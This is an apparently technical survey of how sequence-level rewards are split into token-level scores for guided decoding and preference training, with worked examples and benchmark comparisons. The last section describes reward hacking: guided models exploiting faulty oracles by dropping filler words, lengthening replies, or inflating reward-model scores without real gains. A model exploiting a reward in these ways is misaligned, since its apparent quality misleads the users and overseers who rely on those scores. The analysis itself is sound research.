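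In the A/B model, each text consists of two choices, an opening (A or B) and an ending that the oracle accepts or rejects. The exact score of a choice is the logarithm of the factor by which guidance multiplies its probability. An accepted text that begins with B scores 0.693 for its opening and 0.511 for its ending, a total of 1.204. An accepted text that begins with A scores −1.099 and 2.303, which add up to the same total. The table compares these scores with two other ways of splitting the total. Rejected endings always score minus infinity, so the oracle accepts every guided text.

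| Split | Scores for A and its ending | Scores for B and its ending | Texts that begin with A | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −1.099, 2.303 | 0.693, 0.511 | 20% | 1.20 |
| All on the ending | 0, 1.204 | 0, 1.204 | 60% | 1.59 |
| Credit to A | 1.204, 0 | 0, 1.204 | 83% | 2.13 |

Any two splits with the same totals differ only by shifts between neighbouring tokens. Each unfinished prefix has a number Φ that is added to the score of its last token and subtracted from the score of whatever token comes next, so the text's total stays the same. Setting Φ to 1.099 after A and −0.693 after B turns the exact scores into those in the second row. These shifts don't change a loss that uses only the totals, but guided decoding is very sensitive to them because it uses one score at a time.

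### The log-ratio of a preference-tuned model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets token scores without training a separate reward model. It assumes that the log odds of someone preferring one text over another equal the difference between their rewards, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. For the best KL-penalised model q*, the reward of a text is η ln(q*(y)/p(y)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when both texts answer the same prompt, so DPO can train a model q directly with the loss

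−ln σ(η ln(q(y₁)/p(y₁)) − η ln(q(y₂)/p(y₂)))

where y₁ is the preferred text and σ turns log odds into a probability.

The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so each token contributes η ln(q(t | prefix)/p(t | prefix)). If training reaches q*, the exact ratio formula makes this contribution equal to

soft value(prefix + t) − soft value(prefix)

The log-ratio is then the gain in soft value from that token, which is the right score for guidance. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Rafailov and colleagues (2024).

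The log-ratio avoids the ambiguity in the table because q is a language model, whose next-token probabilities must add to one. The average of exp(score/η) over the base model's next tokens must therefore be 1 at every prefix, and only one split of a given set of totals meets this condition. The exact scores (with η = 1) meet it. After the opening A, for example, the average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Putting all the credit on the ending gives an average of 0.33 after A and 2 after B, so no language model has those log-ratios.

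Normalisation also fixes the constant for each prompt, but the constant's value isn't meaningful. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the log-ratios. The log-ratios therefore can't be used to work out how often the base model succeeds on that prompt, though guidance doesn't require that information.

### One comparison, two very different models

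The argument for uniqueness requires the totals of all possible texts, but a dataset compares only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose the only comparison prefers an accepted B text to a rejected A text, and training with η = 1 widens the gap between their log-ratios to 2 nats. One model could do this by choosing B 83% of the time, with the endings unchanged. Another could keep the original opening probabilities and change the endings so that the oracle accepts 82% of its A texts and 90% of its B texts. Both models give the recorded preference a probability of 88%, but the oracle would accept 52% of the first model's output and 85% of the second's.

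More comparisons narrow the range of possible token scores, and a network that generalises well may learn sensible ones, but training can also fail badly. Bobbili and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with DPO on the star-graph task. Accuracy fell from 50% to 38% on one type of graph, and from 20% and 33% to zero on the other two types. DPO's loss can fall even when the preferred text becomes less likely, as long as the rejected text's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to texts outside the comparison.

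Berdoz and colleagues use the log-ratio for decoding. At each step, their method considers only tokens whose probability under the DPO-tuned model is at least a set fraction of the highest, and picks the one with the largest log-ratio. The probability threshold is necessary because ratios are unreliable for rare tokens. A token that rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 has a log-ratio of 2.3, compared with 0.7 for a sensible word that rises from 30% to 60%. With one of their Llama models and the UltraFeedback dataset, the method achieved an average score of 2.21 from a test reward model, compared with 0.68 for greedy decoding of the tuned model.

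However, picking the largest log-ratio does not always lead to the highest reward. In Zhou and colleagues' tree, the right branch has a 5% chance of a reward of 1 and the left always gives 0.1. The soft values at η = 1 are 0.08 on the right and 0.10 on the left, so the method would go left and miss the reward of 1. This happens because the soft value includes the KL penalty for the choices still to come, even if that penalty no longer matters for decoding.

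### Autoregressive reward models

DPO's scores depend on the base model p used in training. An autoregressive reward model removes this dependence. It is a separate language model π_r, which scores a text by the log-probability it assigns to that text. Its training loss is DPO's with the p terms removed. During decoding, the system multiplies p(t | prefix) by π_r(t | prefix)^λ, where λ sets the strength of the guidance, so each token needs only one run of each model.

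GenARM (Xu et al., 2025) uses this design for text. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* applies it to questions about images, with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that took 0.4 hours to train. The base model generated the preference data. Its ordinary answer to a question was labelled worse, and a fusion of its answers to several altered versions of the image was labelled better. Guiding LLaVA-1.5-7B this way reportedly improved its scores by 8.6% on MMVet, a general test, and by 6.7% on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture.

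The paper claims that such a reward model is expressive enough to guide a base model to any distribution that an ordinary reward model could reach under the KL-penalised objective. However, training with the preference loss does not always find the right scores, and the A/B model is a counterexample. In this example, accepted texts have a reward of 1 and rejected texts have a reward of 0, η, λ and the scale in the loss all equal 1, and preference data is unlimited.

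The loss is lowest when the log-probability of every text under π_r equals its reward plus a constant. The reward model then gives each of the two accepted texts a probability of 0.37 and each of the two rejected ones 0.13. It gives each opening a probability of 0.5, so it provides no guidance on the first choice. The guided model still opens with A 60% of the time, and the oracle accepts 46% of its output, whereas it would accept 54% with exact guidance.

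A reward model with the same preferences about endings, but which assigns 0.37 to A and 0.63 to B, would give exact guidance. However, it scores the accepted B text 0.55 higher than the accepted A text, which predicts that people would prefer the B text 63% of the time. People are indifferent between the two texts, so the preference loss penalizes this prediction, and training moves the reward model away from the right guidance.

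The two aims conflict because π_r weights all continuations equally, while the success probability weights them by how likely the base model is to write them. The reward model favoured by the loss would give exactly the right distribution if the system could multiply the probabilities of whole texts and rescale once, but rescaling at every token makes the result only approximate. DPO avoids the problem by including p in its loss, but it must be retrained for each new base model. The gains on image questions suggest that the approximation can be useful, although they could also come from learning the style of the fused answers.

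### Adding up token rewards in other ways

Preference-grounded guidance (Yang et al., 2023) trains a network to give each token a reward between 0 and 1, without using the log-ratio. For each prompt, the current language model writes several texts, the evaluator ranks them, and the network learns to make the combined token rewards follow the ranking.

The rewards can't be negative, so adding them favours long texts. Twenty tokens at 0.4 total 8, while ten better tokens at 0.6 total only 6. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried the average, a soft maximum and a soft minimum. The soft maximum suits tasks in which one word matters most, such as writing a short prompt that makes another model classify text correctly. The choice also changes which token scores fit the same ranking. With the soft maximum, a text can rank high because of one token even if the rest have almost no reward, while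 the average requires good scores throughout.

When there are no example texts to imitate, the method reinforces each token by its own reward and ignores later rewards. If the reward network puts all the credit for a good text on its ending, the language model learns nothing about writing the opening. Training therefore depends on how the network divides credit among tokens, which the ranking loss constrains only indirectly.

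The method retrains the reward network as the language model changes. Doing this only in the first half of training saved 25–30% of the compute without much loss in performance.

In January 2025, Yang and colleagues added results from a follow-up that scaled the approach to 8-billion-parameter models and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Llama 3.1 Instruct trained with token rewards scored 49.3 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, compared with 36.6 when trained with a single reward per text. It scored 45.8 against 40.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and nearly the same on MT-Bench, at 7.93 against 7.76. The follow-up also concluded that single tokens were too fine a unit and proposed rewarding segments of text that make sense on their own.

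### Comparing completions of the same prefix

PITA avoids the ambiguity by collecting preferences between completions of the same prefix. The guided model writes the prefix, as in Q♯. The base model then completes it several times by sampling and once greedily, taking its most likely token at each step. A judge compares each sampled completion with the greedy one, and a network learns to predict, from the prefix and the next token, how often the sampled completion wins.

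Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a completion beats the greedy one with probability P, then ln(P/(1 − P)) is the difference between their rewards. Bobbili and colleagues use this to show that

soft value(prefix + t) = r(greedy completion) + η ln(average of (P/(1 − P))^(1/η))

The average runs over the base model's completions after token t. The first term is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels, and preferences alone are enough for exact guidance.

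In practice, PITA takes the average too early. Its network learns the average of P, which the guidance then converts into odds. Suppose that after one token, half the completions win 90% of the time and half win 10% of the time, while after another token every completion wins half the time. The average of P is 0.5 in both cases, so PITA gives the two tokens equal weight. At η = 1, the formula instead averages the odds, which are 9 and 0.11 for the first token, and gives that token 4.6 times the weight of the second. PITA's error is of the same kind as using the mean value in place of the soft value.

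Bobbili and colleagues tested PITA on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B. One version of Q♯ used the true correctness of each answer, and another used a reward model fitted to preferences.

| | Accuracy | Majority vote of 8 | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.1% | 85.8% | – |
| Q♯ with true labels | 78.4% | 88.1% | 2.65 |
| Q♯ with fitted reward model | 67.2% | 78.1% | 2.48 |
| PITA | 77.1% | 86.2% | 6.15 |

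PITA performs almost as well as Q♯, which had access to the right answers, but moves more than twice as far from the base model. Bobbili and colleagues attribute this to PITA's use of a mathematics model as the judge, whereas Q♯ used a rule that checked the answer. PITA's formula may also contribute. It raises a token's odds of winning to the power 1/η, so at η = 0.1, two tokens with winning chances of 90% and 60% would differ in weight by a factor of about 60 million.

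Guidance from the fitted reward model gave worse results than no guidance. Bobbili and colleagues found that the model's training was brittle and sensitive to the amount of data, so the comparison mainly shows that this reward model was poor.

### Comparing tokens that follow different prefixes

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TBPO, which turns a single preference between two finished texts into a comparison at every position. At position t, TBPO treats the preferred text's token as preferred to the other text's token, and the log odds of that preference equal the difference between the two tokens' scores.

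The two tokens usually follow different prefixes, so terms that depend only on the prefix no longer cancel as they do in DPO. If the preferred text is already much better than the other after its first sentence, its next word should not get credit for that difference. TBPO therefore corrects for the difference between the prefixes. One version, TBPO-Q, learns the correction with a small extra output on the language model, and the other, TBPO-A, calculates it from estimated KL divergences.

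Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with a flexible enough model, minimising the loss gives the optimal policy. But their objective, like Mudgal and colleagues', rewards each token by its mean value under the base model and penalises KL one token at a time. Minimising the loss exactly would therefore give the mean-value rule rather than q*.

The assumption that Nguyen and colleagues make about preferences is also odd. They define the probability that one text beats another as the product of the probabilities that each of its tokens wins. If two equally good texts have two tokens each, and each token has a 0.5 probability of winning, then each text beats the other with probability 0.25. These two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.5. The product is the probability of winning at every position, which is much stricter than being preferred overall.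 Their loss, which they describe as a "principled subsequence-level surrogate", is better judged as a training method than as a description of how people choose.

It did well as a training method. The table shows the average score across six benchmarks of general ability. BPO is a useful control because it applies the same family of loss functions to whole texts.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
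| Before preference training | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| BPO | 58.3 | 65.7 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 |

Moving from whole texts to tokens thus added about 2.7 points for Mistral and 4.8 for Llama. On GSM8K, Mistral's accuracy was 39.3% with TBPO-Q and 34.9% with DPO, with standard errors of about 1.3 points. None of these tests measures whether the scores identify the tokens that made a text better. TBPO compares positions only up to the length of the shorter text, so if a 100-token answer is preferred to a 60-token one, the last 40 tokens of the longer answer get no training signal.

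### When moving rewards around is harmless

Shifting credit between tokens can ruin guided decoding, but it need not harm training. Reinforcement learning maximises the total reward and usually credits each token with all the rewards that follow it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. This method adds a reward of Φ(prefix + t) − Φ(prefix) for each token t, where Φ is a function of the text so far. The added rewards sum to Φ of the finished text minus Φ of the prompt. If Φ is zero for every finished text, the total reward of every answer to a given prompt changes by the same amount, so the best model stays the same, with or without a KL penalty.

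Φ can be wrong without changing the total reward for success or failure. Suppose a network predicts that A leads to success 90% of the time, when the true figure is 10%, and training uses the changes in its predictions as rewards instead of the final reward. If the prediction starts at 0.3, A receives 0.6. An accepted ending then receives 0.1 and a rejected one −0.9, so the total is 0.7 for success and −0.3 for failure. An accurately scored B text has the same totals. The mistake about A can slow learning, but the later rewards correct it.

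The later rewards can do so only if the training method counts them. If the method trained each token choice on its own reward alone, as in preference-grounded guidance, this network's rewards would train the model to open with A. If the network's predictions were exact for the current model, the method could safely ignore the later rewards, because the later changes in prediction would average zero. Ignoring them would also remove much of the noise that slows learning from whole texts.

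If each token's reward is the predicted success itself instead of the change in it, the rewards no longer cancel. A text that keeps a predicted success of 0.6 for 20 tokens would receive 12, and one that stopped after ten would receive 6, so the model would learn to write needlessly long texts. Length limits can also cause problems. If generation stops at 500 tokens while Φ is still 0.9, the text keeps a reward for success it didn't achieve.

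### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing a noisy judgement of a whole text too finely makes training unstable. People judge claims, refusals and tone, which belong to sentences more than to words. S2T-RLHF first divides a text's reward among its sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

The method estimates each sentence's share of the reward by replacing the sentence with alternatives and measuring how the reward model's score changes. A bargaining formula then balances the shares so that no single sentence gets the whole reward. A small network, trained along with the language model, sets the weights of the tokens within each sentence. The token rewards add up to the original reward.

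Replacing a sentence while keeping the rest of the text fixed measures what that sentence contributes to the finished text. It does not measure how the sentence influenced the text written after it. If a checker reads only the last line of a mathematical solution, replacing any earlier line would not change the score, and the last line would get all the credit. The method is better suited to reward models whose scores depend on the whole answer.

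Training can also have a different aim even when the total is preserved. In practice, the method multiplies a whole-text advantage (how much better the text did than expected) by the token weights, which can depend on what came later. Suppose tokens X and Y each lead to success half the time, with an advantage of 0.5 for success and −0.5 for failure. If X gets a weight of 0.9 in successful texts and 0.1 in failed ones, and Y always gets 0.5, the weighted advantage averages 0.2 for X and 0 for Y. Training would then favour X, although the two are equally good. It is unclear whether this happens to a noticeable degree in S2T-RLHF.

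Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with their full method on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's responses to those from ordinary whole-text training in about 53% of comparisons and judged them worse in 36.5%. The full method won 54.5% and lost 35.4% against a version that only divided rewards among sentences, and won about 49% and lost 41.6% against one that only refined the token weights. By GPT-4o-mini's judgements, refining the token weights mattered more than dividing rewards among sentences. However, a reward model used as a second judge put the sentence-only version slightly closer to the full method.

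The evidence for stability is more direct. Token-only refinement was more prone to early instability at aggressive settings, while the sentence-only version stayed comparatively stable. The full method reached the highest reward, but it also moved furthest from the reference model, so part of its advantage may come from moving further in the same number of steps.

### Putting the guidance into the weights

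Some methods use extra information to decide how to divide a preference among tokens. *T-REG* (2025) has the language model produce token rewards for its own text by comparing how it writes when prompted for a good answer and when prompted for a bad one. These rewards then regularise the log-ratios learned in preference training. Their quality is limited by how well the model distinguishes good answers from bad ones, but they provide information about individual tokens that preferences between whole answers lack.

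*AlignDistil* (2025) trains a model to match a complete next-token distribution at each position. It builds this target by combining the logits (the scores that become probabilities) of a DPO-tuned model and a reference model. The target can move further from the reference model than the tuned model did. In the A/B example, doubling the exact log-ratios at the first token would raise the probability of B from 80% to 96%. At each position, the model receives a training signal for the whole vocabulary, whereas REINFORCE provides a direct signal only for the sampled token.

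In 2024, Lu and colleagues proposed DiNADO-Merge, which replaces NADO's auxiliary model with a low-rank update to the base model's weights, a small kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute. The ratios between the updated model's probabilities and the base model's then serve as the relative scores that the auxiliary model used to provide. If consistency is exact, as in DiNADO-Hard, these ratios and the predicted success probability for the prompt determine the predicted success probability of every prefix.

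If the prediction for the prompt is 0.3 and the new model has raised the probability of B from 40% to 80%, the prediction after B is 0.3 × 0.8/0.4 = 0.6. Training then corrects such predictions using the oracle's verdicts and the same cross-entropy loss as in NADO. The scores have the same form as DPO's, but yes-or-no verdicts on samples from the old model also reveal the overall success rate, which preferences can't.

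Training still needs the old model's probabilities for comparison. After training, only the new model has to run, so generating text takes no more computation than before. Lu and colleagues also expect greater capacity, because the update can use all the layers of the base model.

### Why the source of the samples matters again

Changing the weights changes what the model writes and how often it succeeds, so mean values learned from the old model's completions go out of date. Roll-outs by the wrong model make an auxiliary model inaccurate for the same reason. The soft value doesn't change as long as the KL penalty still measures distance from the original base model. If the model learns to complete A openings well, the soft value of A stays low because it already includes the KL penalty for that improvement.

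Brantley and colleagues take advantage of this in A*-PO. They estimate each prompt's soft value V once, from base-model samples, and then train with the loss

(η ln(q(y)/p(y)) − (r(y) − V))²

For q*, this is zero on every text, so in principle q* minimises the loss whichever model wrote the training texts. Brantley and colleagues still draw a new text from the current model at each step. A finite set of old samples may contain almost none of the texts that the improved model would write, and a loss of zero on the old texts is little evidence of a low loss on the new ones.

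Another reason is that they use a larger η to estimate V (0.5) than to train (0.001). For a prompt that the base model solves 30% of the time, the estimate would be about 0.535, while the right value for η = 0.001 is 0.9988. With the right value, the training target is to raise the log-probability of correct answers by 1.2 nats. Using the estimate changes that target to 465 nats, which could be reached only if the base model had given those answers almost no chance.

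A constant error in V doesn't ruin training, because the samples come from the current model. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples, so the error doesn't change the average update. It would not cancel on a fixed collection of old texts. A*-PO behaves much like REINFORCE with a baseline calculated in advance.

With A*-PO, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 62.8% to 76.2%, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO, which scores each sampled text relative to others for the same prompt. The lead over PPO is only nine problems out of 500, and A*-PO did not lead with the smaller models. The saving in training time was much clearer, with A*-PO taking 11 hours instead of about 20.

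Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask more generally when a model can learn from texts that another model wrote. They consider updates that weight each text, subtract a baseline from its reward, and may include a KL penalty. At a minimum, an update should leave the best model unchanged once training reaches it. They prove that an update can do this only by using importance sampling, which is impractical for long texts because the weights become too uneven, or by combining a KL penalty with a baseline equal to the soft value of the prompt.

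The second option works because, under q*, reward minus η times the log-ratio equals the soft value for every text. Subtracting the soft value therefore leaves zero for every text, so it doesn't matter which texts the data contain. Without the log-ratio penalty, accepted and rejected texts keep different rewards, and no single baseline can bring both to zero.

If the baseline is too low, the update overvalues every text and pulls the model towards the source of the training texts. In the A/B model with rewards of 1 and 0, η = 1, and training texts written by the base model, the correct baseline is 0.416, and training settles at an acceptance rate of 54%. The rate is 51% with the average reward of 0.3 as the baseline, and 47% with no baseline. A practical way to avoid this error is to use the average penalised reward, r − η ln(q/p), over the texts sampled for each prompt as the baseline, and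 to update it as the model changes. This average equals the soft value when the model reaches q*.

Cao and colleagues show that deliberately lowering the baseline can help by making training more cautious about texts that the data hardly cover. When the baseline is the plain average, their guarantee requires data that cover every model training might produce. With the lowered baseline, the trained model is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any model that the data cover well, even if the data miss other models. Neither version can learn about openings that are missing from the data. If the old texts all began with A, training on them could improve the endings after A but could not reveal that B was a better opening.

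## Guided decoding compared with best-of-K and fine-tuning

Best-of-K, guided decoding and fine-tuning can all be used to approximate the same target distribution, so the choice between them depends on how closely each one does so and what it uses computation for. Best-of-K generates extra drafts, guided decoding trains and runs an auxiliary model, and fine-tuning needs a training run for each reward.

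### When guidance costs less than extra drafts

A program that draws whole texts until the oracle accepts one needs 1/R(prompt) drafts on average. NADO's guided model uses at most twice as much computation per token as the base model. With exact guidance every text would pass, so guidance would save computation whenever the base model succeeds less than half the time. At a success rate of 10%, guidance would need at most 1/5 as much computation as repeated drafting, and at 0.1%, at most 1/500 as much.

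Rohatgi and colleagues explain the saving by comparing two ratios. The first is the largest factor by which q* raises the probability of any whole text, which is 1/R(prompt) for a yes-or-no oracle. The second is the largest factor by which exact guidance raises the probability of any single token. In the earlier example of 30 coin flips, the first ratio is 2³⁰ and the second is 2. Rejecting whole texts takes time proportional to the first ratio, whereas accepting or rejecting one token at a time takes roughly the second ratio times the number of tokens. The per-token ratio can be the larger of the two, contrary to their claim. In the A/B model, the whole-text ratio is 3.3, but after the opening A, guidance multiplies the probability of an accepted ending by 10.

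With an imperfect guide, some guided texts fail too. If a guided text takes c times as much computation as an unguided one and passes with probability a, guidance saves computation only when a is greater than c · R(prompt), where R(prompt) is the probability that an unguided text passes. Suppose the guide has a 1% chance at each token of making a mistake that the model can't recover from. Then only 1.8% of 400-token texts would pass. If guidance doubled the computation per token, it would save computation only if the base model succeeded less than 0.9% of the time.

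Training the guide also requires samples, which must be weighed against the drafts it later saves. Meng and colleagues sampled 80,000 translations for the formality task. If the base model succeeded 10% of the time, guidance would save at least eight drafts per accepted text and offset those samples within 10,000 texts. At a success rate of 40%, it would save only half a draft per accepted text and need 160,000 texts to offset them. These figures leave out the compute used to update the network.

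### What best-of-K already achieves

Best-of-K is hard to beat at a given KL divergence. With a yes-or-no oracle it is exactly optimal, provided it breaks ties at random. If any of the K drafts pass, it returns one of them, and otherwise it returns a rejected one. This keeps the base model's proportions within the accepted texts and within the rejected ones, as the closest distribution with that acceptance rate must. In the A/B model, four drafts raise acceptance from 30% to 76% at a divergence of 0.45 nats, and no method can reach 76% with less. (The usual formula gives 0.64, because it is only an upper bound.)

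Graded rewards give nearly the same result. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant of best-of-K called Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of drafts at random. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average reward.

So an auxiliary model can't improve much on best-of-K's trade-off between reward and divergence, but it can achieve the same trade-off with less compute and reach divergences for which best-of-K would need an impractical number of drafts.

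### Selecting one block at a time

Mudgal and colleagues combined guided decoding with best-of-K. Their blockwise method samples K continuations of M tokens from the base model, scores each with the auxiliary model, keeps the best and repeats from there. If M covers the whole text, this is ordinary best-of-K with the auxiliary model as judge. With a smaller M, a user can start reading once the first M tokens are chosen, instead of waiting for K complete drafts.

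Each choice adds at most ln K − (K − 1)/K nats, so a text of L tokens has a divergence of at most

(ln K − (K − 1)/K) · ⌈L/M⌉

where ⌈L/M⌉ is the number of blocks. With K = 6 the limit is 0.96 nats per block. Three blocks come to 2.88, almost the same as the 2.93 for a single choice among 50 complete drafts. This is how a small K can do the work of a large one: three choices among six select one of 216 possible paths, although the program samples only six texts' worth of tokens.

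Shorter blocks, however, allow the model to move further from its base. A 100-token reply takes four blocks of 32 tokens, which limits the KL divergence to 3.8 nats, or 13 blocks of 8 tokens, which raises the limit to 12.5. Picking the highest-scoring block also moves the model away from its base even when the scores barely differ, whereas exact token-level guidance leaves the probabilities unchanged when a choice doesn't matter. Mudgal and colleagues found that smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL. They didn't test blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the saving over best-of-K would have disappeared.

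### Controlled Decoding's comparisons

These experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used PaLM 2-XXS both as the base model and as the starting point for the auxiliary models. Mudgal and colleagues ran each method at several strengths and plotted reward or win rate against KL divergence from the base model. A higher curve means a higher reward or win rate at the same divergence. The fine-tuning methods in the comparison were PPO, DPO and IPO, a method related to DPO with extra regularisation. DPO and IPO used fresh pairs of replies from the current model as training data.

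The first reward was the length of the reply, which the researchers chose because it can't be wrong. Token-by-token guidance gave a better trade-off between length and divergence than the fine-tuned models. Blockwise CD-Q did better still and matched best-of-K. With K = 6, it gave about the same length and divergence as best-of-50, which is the main evidence for the claim of equal reward with "up to 10x smaller K". Blockwise selection worked much less well with CD-FUDGE, whose length predictions were noisier.

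Guided decoding did less well on the other two tasks. For helpful and harmless replies, with the larger PaLM 2-L as judge, token-by-token guidance offered little improvement over the baselines. Blockwise selection with either auxiliary model was far better than PPO and IPO but did not match best-of-K. In summarisation, too, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but not best-of-K. The claim about a smaller K at equal reward therefore rests on the length task, where the auxiliary model had something easy to predict. When the value of an unfinished reply is harder to predict, best-of-K has an advantage because its reward model scores the finished text.

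Scoring a whole block may also reduce the harm from guidance that arrives a few tokens late.

Blockwise CD-Q samples K continuations and a fine-tuned model writes only one, so comparing them directly is not quite fair. Mudgal and colleagues therefore also applied best-of-K to the DPO model. At equal K (4, 8 or 16), blockwise CD-Q still produced longer replies for the same divergence. They concluded that it is strictly better than DPO even with a fixed budget, but this holds only for length. On helpfulness, adding blockwise CD-Q to a DPO model did no better than adding best-of-K with K = 4.

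### The same network as guide and as judge

Newer results on mathematics allow a more direct comparison, because Zhou and colleagues (2025) used their Q♯ network both to guide each token and to pick the best of eight complete solutions by scoring them.

| | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | MATH, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One unguided solution | 69.1% | 43.9% |
| One guided solution | 78.4% | 46.7% |
| Majority vote of 8 unguided | 85.8% | 57.0% |
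| Best of 8 unguided, chosen by Q♯ | 85.9% | 54.0% |
| Best of 8 guided, chosen by Q♯ | 86.0% | 54.0% |

Using the network to select the best of eight finished drafts added 17 points on GSM8K and 10 on MATH. Using it to guide decoding added 9 and 3. Guiding the eight drafts and then selecting among them added almost nothing over selection alone. The network is evidently more effective for picking out a good finished solution than for guiding decoding towards one.

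Guided decoding and best-of-K also need different amounts of computation. Processing a token takes computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Guiding an 8-billion-parameter model by scoring 20 candidates with a 1-billion-parameter network takes about 8 + 20 = 28 units per token, while writing and judging eight drafts takes 8 × (8 + 1) = 72. Best-of-3 would take about as much computation as guidance, so it would be the fair comparison.

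Guidance seems to add less relative overhead when the base model is large. For Llama 3.1 70B, the same small network adds 20 units to the base model's 70. Besides the 2.5-point gain on MATH reported earlier, guidance raised the accuracy of a majority vote of eight from 69.0% to 72.5%. With Llama 3 70B, the majority vote didn't improve.

Zhou and colleagues also point out that a majority vote over eight guided solutions from the 8B model reaches 60.1%, close to the 60.6% of a single unguided solution from the 70B model. They suggest this as a low-resource alternative. It saves memory but takes more computation, about 224 units per token position compared with 70 for the large model.

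### A task on which fine-tuning failed

The strongest result for guidance over fine-tuning comes from the star-graph task, in which the model must find the path to a given endpoint. Guidance with either kind of value came close to 100% accuracy. The unguided model guessed the first step, so with d paths to choose from, it was right 1/d of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning with REINFORCE or RPO, a variant of DPO, did no better. DPO's accuracy fell to zero, for the reason given in the previous section.

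The shortcut seems difficult to unlearn once a network has learned it. A separate network can learn which first step leads to the endpoint without undoing anything the base model has learned.

The task doesn't show that guidance is better than best-of-K, though, because 16 drafts would include the right one of the five paths 97% of the time, and a program can easily check whether a path reaches the endpoint. Fine-tuning doesn't fail in general, either. A*-PO, the training method from the previous section, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the same 500 MATH problems by more than 13 points, compared with Q♯'s gain of about 3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The base models differ, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but guidance isn't generally better than fine-tuning for reasoning.

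### Guiding only the uncertain tokens

Much of the computation used for guidance goes to tokens that hardly matter. Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore use the auxiliary model only when the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution is high, meaning that several tokens are plausible. The best entropy threshold was usually about 1.0, which in nats is slightly below the entropy of an even choice among three tokens.

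Nearly all the models did best with 20% to 80% of tokens guided. Choosing those tokens at random worked worse, so the benefit depends on which tokens are guided, as well as how many. Guiding only the start of the response was competitive for harmful requests, where the decision to refuse comes early, but did worse on general instructions.

In most settings, guiding about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8. Hu and colleagues estimate that this takes about twice the computation of ordinary decoding, compared with eight times for best-of-8. The figure rises to about three times if the base model's pass is also counted, which is still much less than eight. Combining selective guidance with best-of-K needed 3 to 6 times fewer base-model passes than best-of-K alone at the same quality. It ran 5 to 19 times faster on one GPU but roughly doubled memory use. Best-of-K's drafts are independent, so running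 them in parallel can narrow the gap in waiting time, though not in computation.

Guiding every token with exact soft values would give the best trade-off between reward and KL, so if skipping tokens improves the output, the scores or the rule that applies them must be flawed. Skipping tokens limits the damage from these flaws, but it also misses cases where the base model is confidently wrong. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later in the sequence.

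They also compared guided base models with the official instruct versions, which had been extensively fine-tuned. Each cell shows the score from a Skywork reward model, followed by GPT-4o's rating out of 10.

| | Base | All tokens guided | Some tokens guided | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −10.27 / 3.27 | 12.86 / 8.11 | 12.66 / 8.17 | 7.52 / 5.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general | 2.55 / 6.66 | 4.16 / 6.89 | 6.20 / 6.97 | 4.20 / 6.95 |
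| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 3.67 / 6.63 | 15.95 / 9.56 | 15.45 / 9.34 | 17.92 / 8.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 2.39 / 7.17 | 9.70 / 7.18 | 11.07 / 7.69 | 10.06 / 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | −23.34 / 1.53 | 1.34 / 5.49 | 0.95 / 5.33 | 4.14 / 9.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general | −12.50 / 3.99 | 1.54 / 6.09 | 1.37 / 6.25 | 11.06 / 7.37 |

With selective guidance, the Qwen base models match or beat their instruct versions, but the Llama base model stays well behind its own. Without guidance, the Llama base model repeats itself and often copies the prompt, and reweighting can't supply abilities it lacks. This isn't a controlled comparison of guidance with fine-tuning, because the instruct models weren't trained on the reward that guided the base models.

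### When the oracle is wrong

All three approaches can exploit a faulty oracle. Meng and colleagues noticed that NADO tends to remove words such as "hmm", which may be an example. Removing them makes a sentence more formal, but a system that did nothing else would also score well. The published measures would hardly reveal this, because the classifier that graded the output came from the same formality dataset as the oracle, and BLEU compared the output with fluent rewrites, which would probably leave out the same words.

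A similar fault appears in Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, where guidance towards helpful and harmless replies also made the replies longer. When they added a penalty to keep the length unchanged, the win rate fell, so some of the improvement had depended on length. They applied the penalty during decoding by combining two existing auxiliary models, so they didn't have to retrain anything.

In the table above, guiding every token raised Qwen3-4B's reward score on general instructions from 2.39 to 9.70, but GPT-4o's rating barely changed, from 7.17 to 7.18. Hu and colleagues say that the GPT-4o ratings help rule out reward hacking, and most rows support this, but this row looks like over-optimisation. Guiding only some tokens raised both scores, with GPT-4o's rating reaching 7.69. GPT-4o rated only 100 responses per test, so the difference between 7.18 and 7.69 could partly be chance.

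An unsuitable guide can make a model perform worse. In the reported results, ARGS, an earlier method that applies a whole-text reward model directly to unfinished text, lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score on general instructions from 1.81 to −9.57.

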